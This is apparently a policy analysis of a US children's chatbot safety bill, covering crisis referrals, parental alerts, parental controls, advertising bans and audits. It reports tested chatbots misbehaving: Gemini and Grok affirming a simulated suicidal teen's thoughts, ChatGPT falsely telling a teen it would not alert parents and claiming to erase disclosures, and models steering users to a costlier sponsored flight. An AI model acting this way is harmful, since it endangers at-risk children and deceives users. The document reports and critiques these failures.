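For prompts about suicide and self-harm alone, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. These rates are lower than the near-perfect rates in the scripted study partly because that study also counted referrals to other people, such as a trusted adult. Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

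OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version didn't necessarily cause the decline. The institute also didn't measure how often its graders agreed. ChatGPT sometimes made the opposite mistake, giving a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one. Teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals may stop reading them.

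A referral can also accompany a harmful answer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes four chatbots' replies to a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring her to help. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. These are individual conversations, so they don't show how often each chatbot fails. Grok's reply would pass a test for referrals alone, but it might break the bill's separate ban on encouraging suicidal thoughts.

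### When the child refuses help

If a child continues to express suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm themselves or others, the provider would have to "consider and document clinical best practices" for further intervention. The bill doesn't list specific steps. The provider would have to follow its own protocol, but that protocol could require very little. For example, a company could consult psychiatrists, record their advice and decide to show the same hotline number again.

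This part of the bill addresses a real weakness. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* used scripted conversations in which the user turned down every referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. It found that chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help, and that newer versions persisted less. A company's chatbot could therefore score almost perfectly on a test of first replies but stop recommending help soon afterwards. *DistressBench* also found lower scores in conversations with several exchanges (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%).

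A child may also disclose a crisis and then take it back. A tester for the Youth AI Safety Institute told ChatGPT about hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it recommended talking to an adult. A useful protocol would need to keep treating such a user as at risk, at least for a while.

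Still, repeated referrals may not help. These tests used invented users, so they can't show whether a fifth referral persuades a teenager to call or to close the app. A chatbot could vary its approach by asking whether the child is alone, or by offering to help write a message to an adult they trust. Clinicians won't always agree on the best reply either. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

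### When a parent must be told

A provider would have to notify a parent only if the child had parental settings or an account linked to a parent's. It would have to send the notice "as soon as feasibly possible", for instance by email, text message or push alert.

The duty applies if the provider or its chatbot determines that the child is at imminent risk of suicide. It also applies if the child has suffered, or will suffer, any covered harm in connection with using the chatbot. Covered harms include financial loss and unlawful discrimination, but use of the chatbot must have caused the harm.

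| Situation | Would the provider owe notice? |
|---|---|
| A child with a linked parent is at imminent risk of suicide | Yes, whatever the cause |
| The same child has no linked parent or parental settings | No |
| A linked child self-harms for reasons unrelated to the chatbot | Probably not, unless suicide is imminent |
| A chatbot's advice causes a linked child's eating disorder | Yes |
| A linked child loses savings because of a chatbot's advice | Yes, if the loss was foreseeable |
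| A linked child threatens to hurt a classmate | Probably not |

The third case is the most worrying, because parents would surely expect to hear about it. The causation test also gives providers a reason not to alert parents. Before sending an alert about an eating disorder, a company would have to conclude that its product had caused the disorder, and the family could later use that alert in court. Congress could fix both problems by requiring notice of serious self-harm or an eating disorder whatever the cause. The rival CHATBOT Act avoids the causation question by requiring notice when a minor asks about committing suicide, according to the Office of Senator John Curtis.

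A provider could withhold notice if there was a reasonable basis, "as determined by the Commission", to believe that telling the parent would not be in the child's interest. The FTC can't decide each case as it happens, so it would need to publish rules in advance. A rule might let a provider withhold an alert when a child has described violence by the parent who would receive it. But the bill sets no deadline for such rules, and until they existed, a provider that withheld an alert to protect a child would risk breaking the law.

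When a parent set up the controls or linked the accounts, the provider would have to tell the child, clearly and in suitable language, that the parent might receive the alerts. The bill doesn't require a reminder when a crisis begins, even if that is a year later.

### OpenAI's alerts to parents

OpenAI already sends alerts of this kind as part of the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, described in its *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). Software checks for signs that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained staff then reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out.

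In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. It has since added alerts about disordered eating, which its trained reviewers also check. The bill doesn't require human review, and it probably wouldn't require the alerts about violence. But the bill's trigger for notifying parents covers harms for which OpenAI has announced no alert, such as financial loss.

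An alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts with more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. Testers posing as four different teenagers made explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No alerts arrived. Separate tests lasting several weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the teenage version launched, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour, but neither gave the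 time of the conversation that prompted it.

OpenAI disputed the result. It said accounts may need a few hours to link fully, so much of the testing could have ended before the alerts were active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The institute's report confirms that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer, but doesn't give the number in each group.

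The test therefore shows that the system can miss explicit disclosures, but not how often it does. The institute also suggests that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message, but four alerts are too few to establish that. The waiting period is also a problem, because the bill's duty would begin as soon as the accounts were connected. The institute found that mental health apps designed for teenagers responded faster, phoning a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

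### From 1 million children to 180 parents

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million child users, of whom 2,000 are at imminent risk of suicide. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other children. One child in ten has a linked parent.

| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Child users | 2,000 | 998,000 |
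| Children flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 |
| Flagged children with a linked parent | 180 | 998 |

The detector raises 11,780 alerts, and about 15% are correct. If the provider sent every alert it could, 1,178 parents would receive one, and 998 of those would be false alarms. The detector misses 200 of the children at risk and correctly flags another 1,620 who have no linked parent to notify. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

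The example assumes that 0.2% of children are at imminent risk, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate for users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. Many of those users may not be in immediate danger. If only 200 children in the example were at imminent risk, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. If they correctly dismissed nine in ten of them, but also wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real cases, parents would receive about 262 alerts, of which 162, or 62%, would be right. But 18 parents of children in real danger would no longer be alerted. At five minutes each, reviewing all 11,780 alerts would take about 980 hours, while reviewing only those for linked accounts would take about 98. A company that used reviewers only to decide whether to notify parents would have little reason to look at alerts from unlinked accounts.

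False alarms matter much less for a referral than for a notice to a parent, because a child who didn't need a hotline number can ignore it. A provider could therefore use a low threshold for showing crisis resources and a higher one for contacting a parent. The bill allows this, since suicidal thoughts are enough for a referral, but a provider must tell a parent only if there is an imminent risk of suicide or a covered harm.

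Linking more accounts would help more than improving the detector. If the detector caught 99% of the children at risk, it would correctly flag 198 with linked parents, 18 more than before. If one child in five had a linked parent instead of one in ten, the original detector would correctly flag 360 such children. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many families have linked accounts, as Common Sense Media pointed out in August. Children whose parents are absent or hostile may be less likely to have linked accounts.

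### Safety and confidentiality

The argument for notifying parents is that they can do things a chatbot can't, such as sitting with the child, making the home safer and taking the child to hospital. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only after his death. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise false alarms, but argues that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. Notifying parents in an emergency also fits ordinary medical practice, since doctors who promise teenagers confidentiality usually make an exception when a patient's life is in danger.

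The strongest objection to notifying parents is that some children aren't safe at home. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. Her mother was dead, so any alert would probably have gone to her father. One message in the tests warned that he would become violent if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure for all four teenagers, including her. Alerting the father could put a child like her in more danger, and she might need a child protection worker or a relative instead.

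Notifying parents may also discourage teenagers from confiding. The best-known evidence comes from doctors' offices. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 high school students in California, randomly varying what the doctor said about confidentiality. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% of students said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% when the doctor explained its limits and 53% when the doctor didn't mention it.

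This supports both sides, since some teenagers will avoid a service that might tell their parents, but an honest explanation of the limits reassured more students than no explanation did. The students were reacting to an imaginary appointment, and teenagers may trust a chatbot for different reasons. But the result favours the bill's requirement to tell children about alerts in advance, and suggests that providers should repeat the explanation.

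In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT told a user posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager who believed that and later saw a parent receive an alert would have good reason not to confide in the chatbot again.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that gives adults more control by letting them choose someone the company may notify in a crisis. ChatGPT first tells the user that this person may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. A similar feature could let teenagers name an aunt or a school counsellor as a second contact. This would help a child with one dangerous parent and might persuade others to keep talking.

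On balance, the case for telling a parent is strong when a child may die within hours, provided there is a reliable exception for dangerous homes. The case is much weaker for the bill's other triggers. For example, a teenager who has lost money because of a chatbot's advice may have plenty of time to decide whom to tell.

### The ban on training with crisis data

The bill would let providers use data from the crisis protocol only to detect, respond to and refer a crisis involving "the specific user". They couldn't use it for advertising, product development, AI training or any other commercial purpose. Conversations about a crisis are some of the most private a child can have, and without this limit a company could use them to make its chatbot more engaging. OpenAI says ChatGPT's default settings currently allow it to improve its models using conversations from teenagers whose accounts are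 linked to a parent's, although the parent can turn this off.

But the software that detects crises is also an AI system that improves by learning from examples. In the illustration above, the 9,980 false alarms could help it learn to distinguish a child in danger from one quoting a song lyric. The bill would bar the provider from using them for training. Without that training, the software would miss more children in danger or send more parents needless alerts.

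It is also unclear how much data the ban covers. It applies to anything the provider processes "in connection with" the protocol. If the detector scans every message, the ban could cover every conversation on the service, including those of adults. A court might limit the ban to conversations the software flags, but then, oddly, the company could train its detector on crises it missed and later found, but not on the ones it caught.

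Even measuring performance could be a problem, because it goes beyond helping "the specific user". OpenAI, for example, uses data from real conversations to find risks and check whether its changes work, which helps future users. Yet the bill also requires providers to consider data from actual use in their yearly risk assessments.

Companies could train their detectors on invented conversations instead of real ones, such as those clinicians write for safety tests. This would protect children's privacy, but invented conversations may lack the slang and indirect hints that real teenagers use. A narrow exception would work better. Congress could let providers use real crisis conversations only to test and improve detection, after removing names and other identifying details. Some privacy risk would remain, because an intimate conversation can identify a child even without a name.

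The ban on sharing crisis data needs a similar correction. Its only exception is for the bill's crisis notifications, which go to parents. When OpenAI announced its alerts, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Read literally, the bill could stop the company from giving an ambulance crew the child's details. A court would probably resist that reading, but the bill should make clear that companies can share this information in such an emergency.

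## Parental settings, advertising and children's data

The SAFE KIDS Act would require every provider to build the parental settings described in Section 4(a)(7), but families would not have to use them. Crisis alerts would reach only parents who had set up parental settings or linked their account to their child's. The bill's safety rules would apply to a child whether or not a parent used the settings. Section 5 would restrict advertising to children and the trade in their data.

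### The eight tools

Parents must be able to reach the settings through a web browser or a separate app, so they wouldn't need to install the chatbot. The U.S. Senate text lists eight tools the settings must include. The table compares them with the controls OpenAI offered parents of ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 in late October 2026.

| Under the bill, a parent could | ChatGPT's nearest equivalent |
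|---|---|
| Control whether the chatbot uses memory, and how much | On/off switch for saved memories |
| Control whether the provider trains the chatbot on the child's personal information, and on which information | On/off switch for all conversations |
| Control the preferences for how the chatbot interacts with the child | Switches for sensitive content and study mode |
| Limit how long and at what times of day the child uses it | "Quiet hours", but no limit on total time |
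| Limit or disable each distinct feature | Switches for voice, image generation, health and a few others |
| See the name of each chatbot the child uses and how long each interaction lasts | None |
| Protect the settings with a PIN, and get an alert if anyone enters a wrong PIN or tries to unlink the child | No PIN, but a notice if the teenager unlinks |
| Disable access for a child under 13 | None, because OpenAI's minimum age is 13 |

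OpenAI would have to add a time limit, a usage report and a PIN, and make several switches more precise. The control over training on a child's conversations would probably be the hardest to refine. If a parent allowed training on homework but not on health questions, OpenAI would have to sort the conversations by subject, and one conversation can contain both.

Google lets children under 13 use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts, and Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page rates that version "High Risk". Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, so it might argue that it needs no parental settings, because section 4 applies to chatbots "made available to children". But the bill would make Anthropic treat every unverified user as a child, which weakens that argument.

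The required tools wouldn't have to let parents read a child's conversations. A parent might see that a child used ChatGPT for 50 minutes on Tuesday, but not what the child discussed. The list of tools is a minimum, so a provider could choose to offer transcripts, although the settings must also draw on research into supporting children's autonomy. ChatGPT's current controls don't show parents any conversations either.

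The bill doesn't settle what counts as one chatbot, which affects how much parents would learn from a usage report. A child who spent three hours on Character.AI could have been doing a history quiz or a romantic role-play. If each character counted as a separate chatbot, parents would see the character's name, which might be enough to prompt a conversation with the child. Each provider would report only on its own products, so the parents of a child who used apps from four providers would have to set up four sets of controls.

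The tool for under-13s lets parents turn off access but does not itself impose a ban, and it works through the child's linked account. A nine-year-old whose mother had turned off access could still open the same chatbot without logging in. The provider would have to show that child the restricted version, but the mother's settings would not apply.

### Promoting, testing and reporting changes

Providers would have to promote the settings "actively and regularly" to parents, with reminders, updates and tutorials. That's easy once a parent has linked an account, because the provider has their contact details. But it can't identify the parents who haven't linked one, and they most need to hear about the settings. The provider could advertise to the public or ask children for a parent's email address, but a teenager who didn't want controls would have little reason to give the right one.

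The bill also doesn't specify how a provider should check that the adult on a linked account is the parent. A teenager could open a second account and link to it. ChatGPT lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so this could also prevent the real parent from linking.

Providers would have to test their designs regularly with representative groups of children and parents, and record the design decisions that followed. The bill doesn't specify how often to test or what result counts as a pass. Even so, the tests could catch a common problem: parents misunderstanding what a control does. For example, ChatGPT's Study Hours sets a daily period in which a teenager's new chats start in a tutoring mode. Parents could easily take the name to mean that the teenager can't have ChatGPT do their homework during that period. Asking 20 parents what the setting does would show how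 many of them believe this.

The provider would have to tell a parent "as soon as feasibly possible" if their child changed or disabled a setting the parent had configured, for example by switching off a content filter. This requirement may not apply if a teenager gets around a control without switching it off, which is possible with some of ChatGPT's controls.

The same part of the bill limits how far a company could shift responsibility to families. If a father turned off a content filter and his daughter later came to harm, the provider couldn't use his choice as a defence in a lawsuit. This partly addresses the Raines' and Megan Garcia's objection to burdening parents, but it might also make companies reluctant to let parents loosen any protection.

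### How ChatGPT's controls performed

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested several of ChatGPT's controls between July and September 2026. Study Hours works by adding "@study" to the start of a teenager's messages. Testers had to delete that word only once per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. With Study Hours on, 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account included a "Show me the answer" button, so testers often didn't need to delete the word.

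Quiet Hours was much stronger, because it shut the teenager out of the app for the period the parent had chosen, with no prefix to delete. But it followed the clock on the teenager's device, so the teenager could reopen the app by changing the time zone. The institute recommends enforcing the parent's schedule instead, which seems easy to do. Until OpenAI made that change, the FTC could reasonably say that Quiet Hours wasn't the time-of-day limit the bill requires.

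A limit on total use would have to count time across chats, and tests of ChatGPT's break reminders suggest that it might fail to do so. In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teenage version, the testers saw only two reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split among several chats.

In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an advocacy group, ran a test with a simulated teenager's account and found delays before the controls took effect, exposure to risky content and weaknesses around purchases made in chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the teenage experience, so the test is a poor guide to the current product. But the company still warns in its instructions that some changes don't take effect immediately and that existing conversations may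 keep their old settings.

A teenager can also avoid the controls. Consumer Reports notes that children can open a new ChatGPT account with a different email address or use the service without logging in. The bill's default for unverified users would make both options less attractive, but the teenager would still escape the parent's time limits. The parent would also get no alert, because no setting would have been changed.

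### How many parents would use the settings

Parents can't set limits on chatbots they don't know their teenager uses. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from autumn 2025, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. So even if every parent who answered yes was right, about one in five teenage users had a parent who didn't know. If half of the parents who knew set up controls, at most 40% of teenage users would have them.

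Half is a plausible guess because it is close to the share of families that use parental controls on phones. In research covering the US and Australia, FOSI found that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device, while 68% had at least one household rule. Among families that used controls on any device, 81% to 86% of parents and children said they worked, depending on the control.

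That is encouraging, but it measures opinion. A parent whose child has secretly got round a control will probably say that it works. Families who use controls may also supervise their children more closely in other ways, so even if their children came to less harm, that wouldn't show that the controls were responsible. Neither FOSI's survey nor the tests of ChatGPT can show whether the controls reduce harm. A fair test would offer the settings to randomly chosen families and compare their children's sleep, mood and chatbot use with those of other families several months later.

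The case for the settings therefore rests on their direct effects. A working schedule keeps a chatbot closed at 2 a.m., and a parent who sees four hours of nightly use has a reason to ask about it. But most children probably wouldn't have a parent who uses the settings, so protections that need no action from a parent matter more.

### EFF's objection and the sponsors' case

EFF has attacked the CHATBOT Act, saying it would force one style of parenting on every family. Curtis and Schiff sponsor that bill too, along with Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026), the bill would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a parent's family account, and would require a parent's consent before a user known to be a teenager could open an account. Family accounts would give parents a full record of their child's conversations.

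In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) presents EFF's argument that Congress should leave decisions about children's AI use to families and AI companies instead of prescribing one system of monitoring. Some parents supervise closely, others set a few general rules, and many are still deciding what role AI should play in schoolwork. Mullin also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases, and could be exposed in family disputes.

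Much of this doesn't apply to the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require parental consent only for selling or sharing a child's data. A 17-year-old would not need permission to ask a chatbot about the French Revolution. The bill also would not require companies to give parents access to conversations, so it would not create a special archive of them, though chatbot companies store many conversations anyway.

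Other criticisms of the CHATBOT Act do apply to the SAFE KIDS Act. Mullin objects to alerts when a teenager tries to bypass the controls, and the SAFE KIDS Act would require similar alerts for wrong PINs and attempts to unlink accounts. EFF also complains that the CHATBOT Act treats a high school senior much like an elementary school pupil. The same is true of the SAFE KIDS Act, in that a parent could apply the same controls to a child of 7 or 17. The only control specific to an age group is the switch for under-13s. Providers must consider different ages in their risk assessments and reflect the results in the settings, which should lead to some differences by age, but the bill doesn't require the controls to loosen as a child grows up.

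The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that mandatory controls would lock in the product designs in use when the law passed and assume that one design suits every chatbot. The SAFE KIDS Act has this weakness too. A talking toy and a four-person company's study app would need the same eight tools as ChatGPT, however few features they had. Reason says the CHATBOT Act also requires the controls to start at their strictest settings, but the SAFE KIDS Act is more flexible and does not.

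The sponsors made their case in April, before EFF's post. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) says parents should be able to limit harmful features, protect privacy and guide how chatbots interact with their children. *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator John Curtis's office, adds that some companies have used rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep adolescents using their products longer.

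That suggests a good reply to EFF, which is that without a law, families still get a standard arrangement, but the company chooses it. On OpenAI's accounts for teenagers, memory, voice and training on their conversations are on by default, and Quiet Hours is off. Requiring a company to give parents a choice restricts the company much more than the family. Ambrose, who opposes much of what the SAFE KIDS Act would do, also wants legislation to give parents easy tools for adjusting a chatbot's features, because a feature harmful for one child may be valuable for another.

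EFF has a stronger argument about teenagers' own interests, which can differ from their parents'. The settings would let a parent shut off a 17-year-old's access at particular times or disable any feature, without giving a reason. The bill makes an exception for crisis alerts that would not be in the child's interest, but it has no similar exception for the settings. Still, a system that withholds conversations from parents leaves a teenager considerably more privacy than the CHATBOT Act would.

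### Advertising and the sale of data

Section 5 would ban a provider from advertising to child users, including by placing products in conversations. This ban goes further than the CHATBOT Act, which, as eWeek explains, would stop companies from using a minor's personal data to target advertisements but still allow some age-appropriate ones. It would also be easier to enforce than the advertising item in section 4's list of misleading behaviours, because the FTC wouldn't need to prove that the company acted recklessly or that a child took the chatbot for a human.

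The bill doesn't define advertising. When the Youth AI Safety Institute opened free accounts for 13-year-olds, it saw no advertisements, but ChatGPT's replies often recommended products with photographs, prices and links to buy them. Such a recommendation probably isn't advertising if nobody pays for it, but it would look much more like advertising if the company earned a commission on each sale. The ban might even cover a message inviting a teenager to upgrade to a paid plan, since that promotes the provider's own product.

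Product placement is worth singling out because a recommendation inside a reply looks like advice, while an advertisement beside the reply is easy to recognise. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models, in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much. The paper found that users could defeat the steering with a short request for a table, but few children would know to try that.

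The bill also bans "cross-context behavioral advertising" aimed at children, which means using information about a child's activity across different companies, websites or apps to target advertisements at them. If a girl asked a chatbot about running shoes and then saw shoe advertisements on an unrelated website, the provider could have broken this rule by taking part in the targeting. Because the bill has a broader ban on advertising to child users, this rule is probably useful for covering advertisements that appear outside the chatbot.

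Providers could not sell a child's personal information, or share it for that kind of advertising, without "verifiable parental consent". The provider would have to tell a parent how it collects, uses and discloses the data, and the parent would have to agree freely beforehand. The bill makes exceptions for courts and law enforcement. A provider also could not make a child's access depend on that consent, or on handing over more information than the chatbot reasonably needs.

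The bill's advertising bans apply only to chatbot providers. If a parent agreed to let a provider share a child's data with an advertising network, the bill would not stop the network from using that data to target the child elsewhere.

The heading of the data clause refers to the "sale, sharing, or use" of children's information, but the ban itself covers only selling and sharing. Apart from the special rules for age and crisis data, a provider could therefore still use children's conversations internally, including to train its models. Parents could turn training off with the second of the eight tools, but the bill doesn't require it to be off by default. Congress could require that by adding a few words to the list of tools, which would protect children whose parents never open the settings.

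Even the narrower ban could affect OpenAI. The company says it doesn't sell personal data, but the Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI shares limited information with marketing partners, some of it through cookies, to promote its products on other sites. If that included data about children, it could count as "sharing" under the bill and require a parent's consent.

Section 5 also bans interface designs that mislead a reasonable child or parent, or interfere with their choices or their ability to find and use a safety setting. A provider can break this rule through carelessness alone. It would probably do so by hiding the training switch several menus deep, or by asking a child who turned on a time limit to confirm the choice five times. It is less clear whether the rule bans a visible switch that starts in the position the company prefers. The "reasonable child" standard is also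 hard to apply, because a design that is clear to a 16-year-old may confuse a 7-year-old.

### What the bill would add to COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, is the main federal law on children's data. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at those children and to services whose operators know that a user is under 13.

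Mullin writes that compliance is so difficult that many companies, including those behind Instagram, TikTok and ChatGPT, bar children under 13. Some children still get in, but the bans let a company say it has no users under 13 unless there is evidence otherwise.

COPPA covers only children under 13, so the SAFE KIDS Act would make the most difference to teenagers. A company could still collect a 15-year-old's data without asking a parent, but would need consent to sell it. For a ten-year-old, COPPA already requires consent to collect data, so the bill would mainly add a ban on advertising that a parent couldn't waive.

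The bill uses COPPA's definition of personal information, which mainly covers details that identify a child or let someone contact them, and other information linked to those details. A company might therefore argue that it could sell children's conversations after removing names and account numbers, even though a conversation could still identify a child to anyone who knew the family.

EFF would rather regulators use existing laws, including COPPA and the ban on deceptive practices. It also points to an FTC study of AI companies, opened in September 2025, as a better basis for legislation. This position is reasonable for younger children, because COPPA already requires parental consent and the problem is enforcement. It offers much less to a 14-year-old, whom COPPA doesn't protect. The FTC could act if a company lied to that teenager about its advertising, but not simply because it advertised.

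### A chatbot that lives on advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of the Free plan and Go, a low-cost paid plan (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. The advertisements reportedly brought in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks of starting.

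ChatGPT's advertisements are labelled and appear below its replies. OpenAI says they don't influence the replies and that advertisers never see users' conversations. The system chooses advertisements partly by the subject of the current chat and, if the user allows personalisation, by past chats and memory. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that advertisers pay per view or per click through an auction. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, so this part of the bill would not reduce its revenue.

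OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to accounts it has identified as belonging to someone under 18, which already matches part of section 5. But the Youth AI Safety Institute points out that this policy appears in help articles and not in the company's legal terms, so OpenAI could withdraw it. The policy also protects only the minors OpenAI identifies. The institute's testers spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Under the bill, OpenAI reasonably should have known that such a user was a child, so showing them an advertisement would be unlawful.

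The larger change would affect people who don't log in. OpenAI currently shows them advertisements suitable for all audiences. The bill would treat them all as children, whatever their age, so OpenAI would have to stop showing them these advertisements.

Suppose 9 million adults use a free chatbot, 2 million of them never log in, and the company's software misclassifies 10% of the other 7 million as children. Under OpenAI's current policy, the company could advertise to the 2 million logged-out adults and the 6.3 million it correctly classified as adults. Under the bill, it could advertise only to the 6.3 million, 24% fewer adults. The actual reduction would depend on how many people use the service without an account and how often they use it.

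A company could recover that income by requiring everyone to log in and then trying to show that they are adults. Fewer adults would then be able to use chatbots anonymously, although the bill doesn't forbid anonymous use. The company would also have a financial reason to set its age software leniently, because it would lose advertising revenue from each adult it wrongly restricted and earn some from each child it missed. An auditor examining an ad-funded chatbot should therefore look closely at how many children the company classes as adults.

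## Assessing risks and passing the annual audit

The SAFE KIDS Act would require each provider to look for weaknesses in its chatbot and pay an outside auditor to check that work every year. It would also set up ways for the public to report dangerous incidents and forbid providers from punishing employees who raise concerns.

### What a risk assessment must weigh

Under the U.S. Senate text, a provider would have to assess its chatbot's risks to children before launch, before adding a materially different feature or version, and once a year. The assessment must weigh:

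1. how likely a covered harm is;
2. how the risks differ by age and stage of development;
3. children's known vulnerabilities;
4. data from actual use of the chatbot;
5. relevant research and guidance from regulators.

The list includes likelihood but not severity, so a provider could in theory rank frequent small financial losses above rare suicides. A new product also has no data from use. Its maker could test it on adults or use data from a similar product, but would have to complete the assessment before any trial with children, because the trial would make the chatbot available to them.

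The provider must also consider effects on privacy, data protection and access to information, but only those "resulting from" the risks to children. The bill therefore doesn't clearly require the provider to assess whether its own safeguards limit access to information, for example by stopping a teenager from reading about Hiroshima.

A company that replaces the model behind an unchanged app might argue that it has added nothing materially different. California's new law on companion chatbots, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", is clearer because it counts any update that materially changes a chatbot's performance (final text reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

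The provider would document its assessment but wouldn't have to send it to the FTC. The provider would have to base its safeguards on the findings, and the auditor would later judge whether it had assessed the risks properly.

### A homework assistant with a voice and a memory

Suppose a company offers a homework assistant that covers every school subject for pupils aged 10 to 17. It plans to add spoken conversation and a memory of earlier sessions. These are clearly new features, so the company would have to finish a risk assessment before releasing them.

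The company could start by running the same 400 conversations on the old version and the new one, using simulated pupils like those in the published tests. If 12 conversations went wrong on the old version and 28 on the new, the failure rate would have risen from 3% to 7%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. With only 50 conversations on each version, the same rates would produce about two failures on the old version and four on the new, too small a difference to tell the company much.

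| The company must weigh | It might find | It might respond by |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Most new failures occur in long, personal conversations | Limiting what the assistant remembers, then testing again |
| Age differences | Some 10-year-olds take the voice for a person | Speaking the AI notice aloud in simple words |
| Known vulnerabilities | Lonely pupils come back for company | Removing lines such as "I missed you" |
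| Actual use | Some typed sessions already drift from schoolwork, but no voice data exists | Releasing the feature to a few hundred families first and reviewing the results |
| Research | Relationship-seeking replies increase attachment | Choosing a plainer manner of speaking |

The hardest part is deciding what the assistant should remember. Remembering a girl's trouble with fractions helps it teach her, but if it also remembers her parents' separation, it starts to become a confidant. The company could limit the memory to schoolwork, but then if a pupil mentioned self-harm on Monday, the assistant would have no record of it on Tuesday. The company would therefore need to store crisis information separately, which the bill allows if the company uses the information only to help the same child.

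If a second round of tests cut the failure rate to 4%, the company would still have to decide whether that was low enough, since the bill sets no acceptable rate. A sensible company would record its reasons for launching, because an auditor will ask for them.

### The child safety policy

Before launch, a provider would have to publish a child safety policy on its website. The policy must describe how the provider assesses risks, "any child safety risk" it has identified, its safeguards and content policies, and its parental settings. The homework assistant's provider might warn parents that some children may come to rely on the voice for company, and explain how to switch off the memory.

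A frank list of risks would help parents, but it would also help lawyers suing the company and users looking for weak spots. The bill lets providers remove security-sensitive details from the public summary of an audit but has no such exception for the child safety policy. Many providers would probably respond by describing risks vaguely. California requires only a "high-level description" of how a chatbot prevents harm, which is safer to publish but gives readers less useful information.

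The section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Curtis says providers must update the policy when they identify new risks, but the bill lets them update it at intervals that match their "risk-management practice". A company that reviews its risks once a year could therefore discover a danger in February and leave it out of the policy until December.

### The audit, step by step

The yearly audit would run roughly as follows:

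1. The provider hires an auditor who meets the FTC's standards on conduct, conflicts of interest and competence, and who has experience in AI, child development and child safety. (The bill doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, but presumably the provider would.)
2. The auditor certifies to the FTC that it will take no money or gifts from a chatbot provider during the audit.
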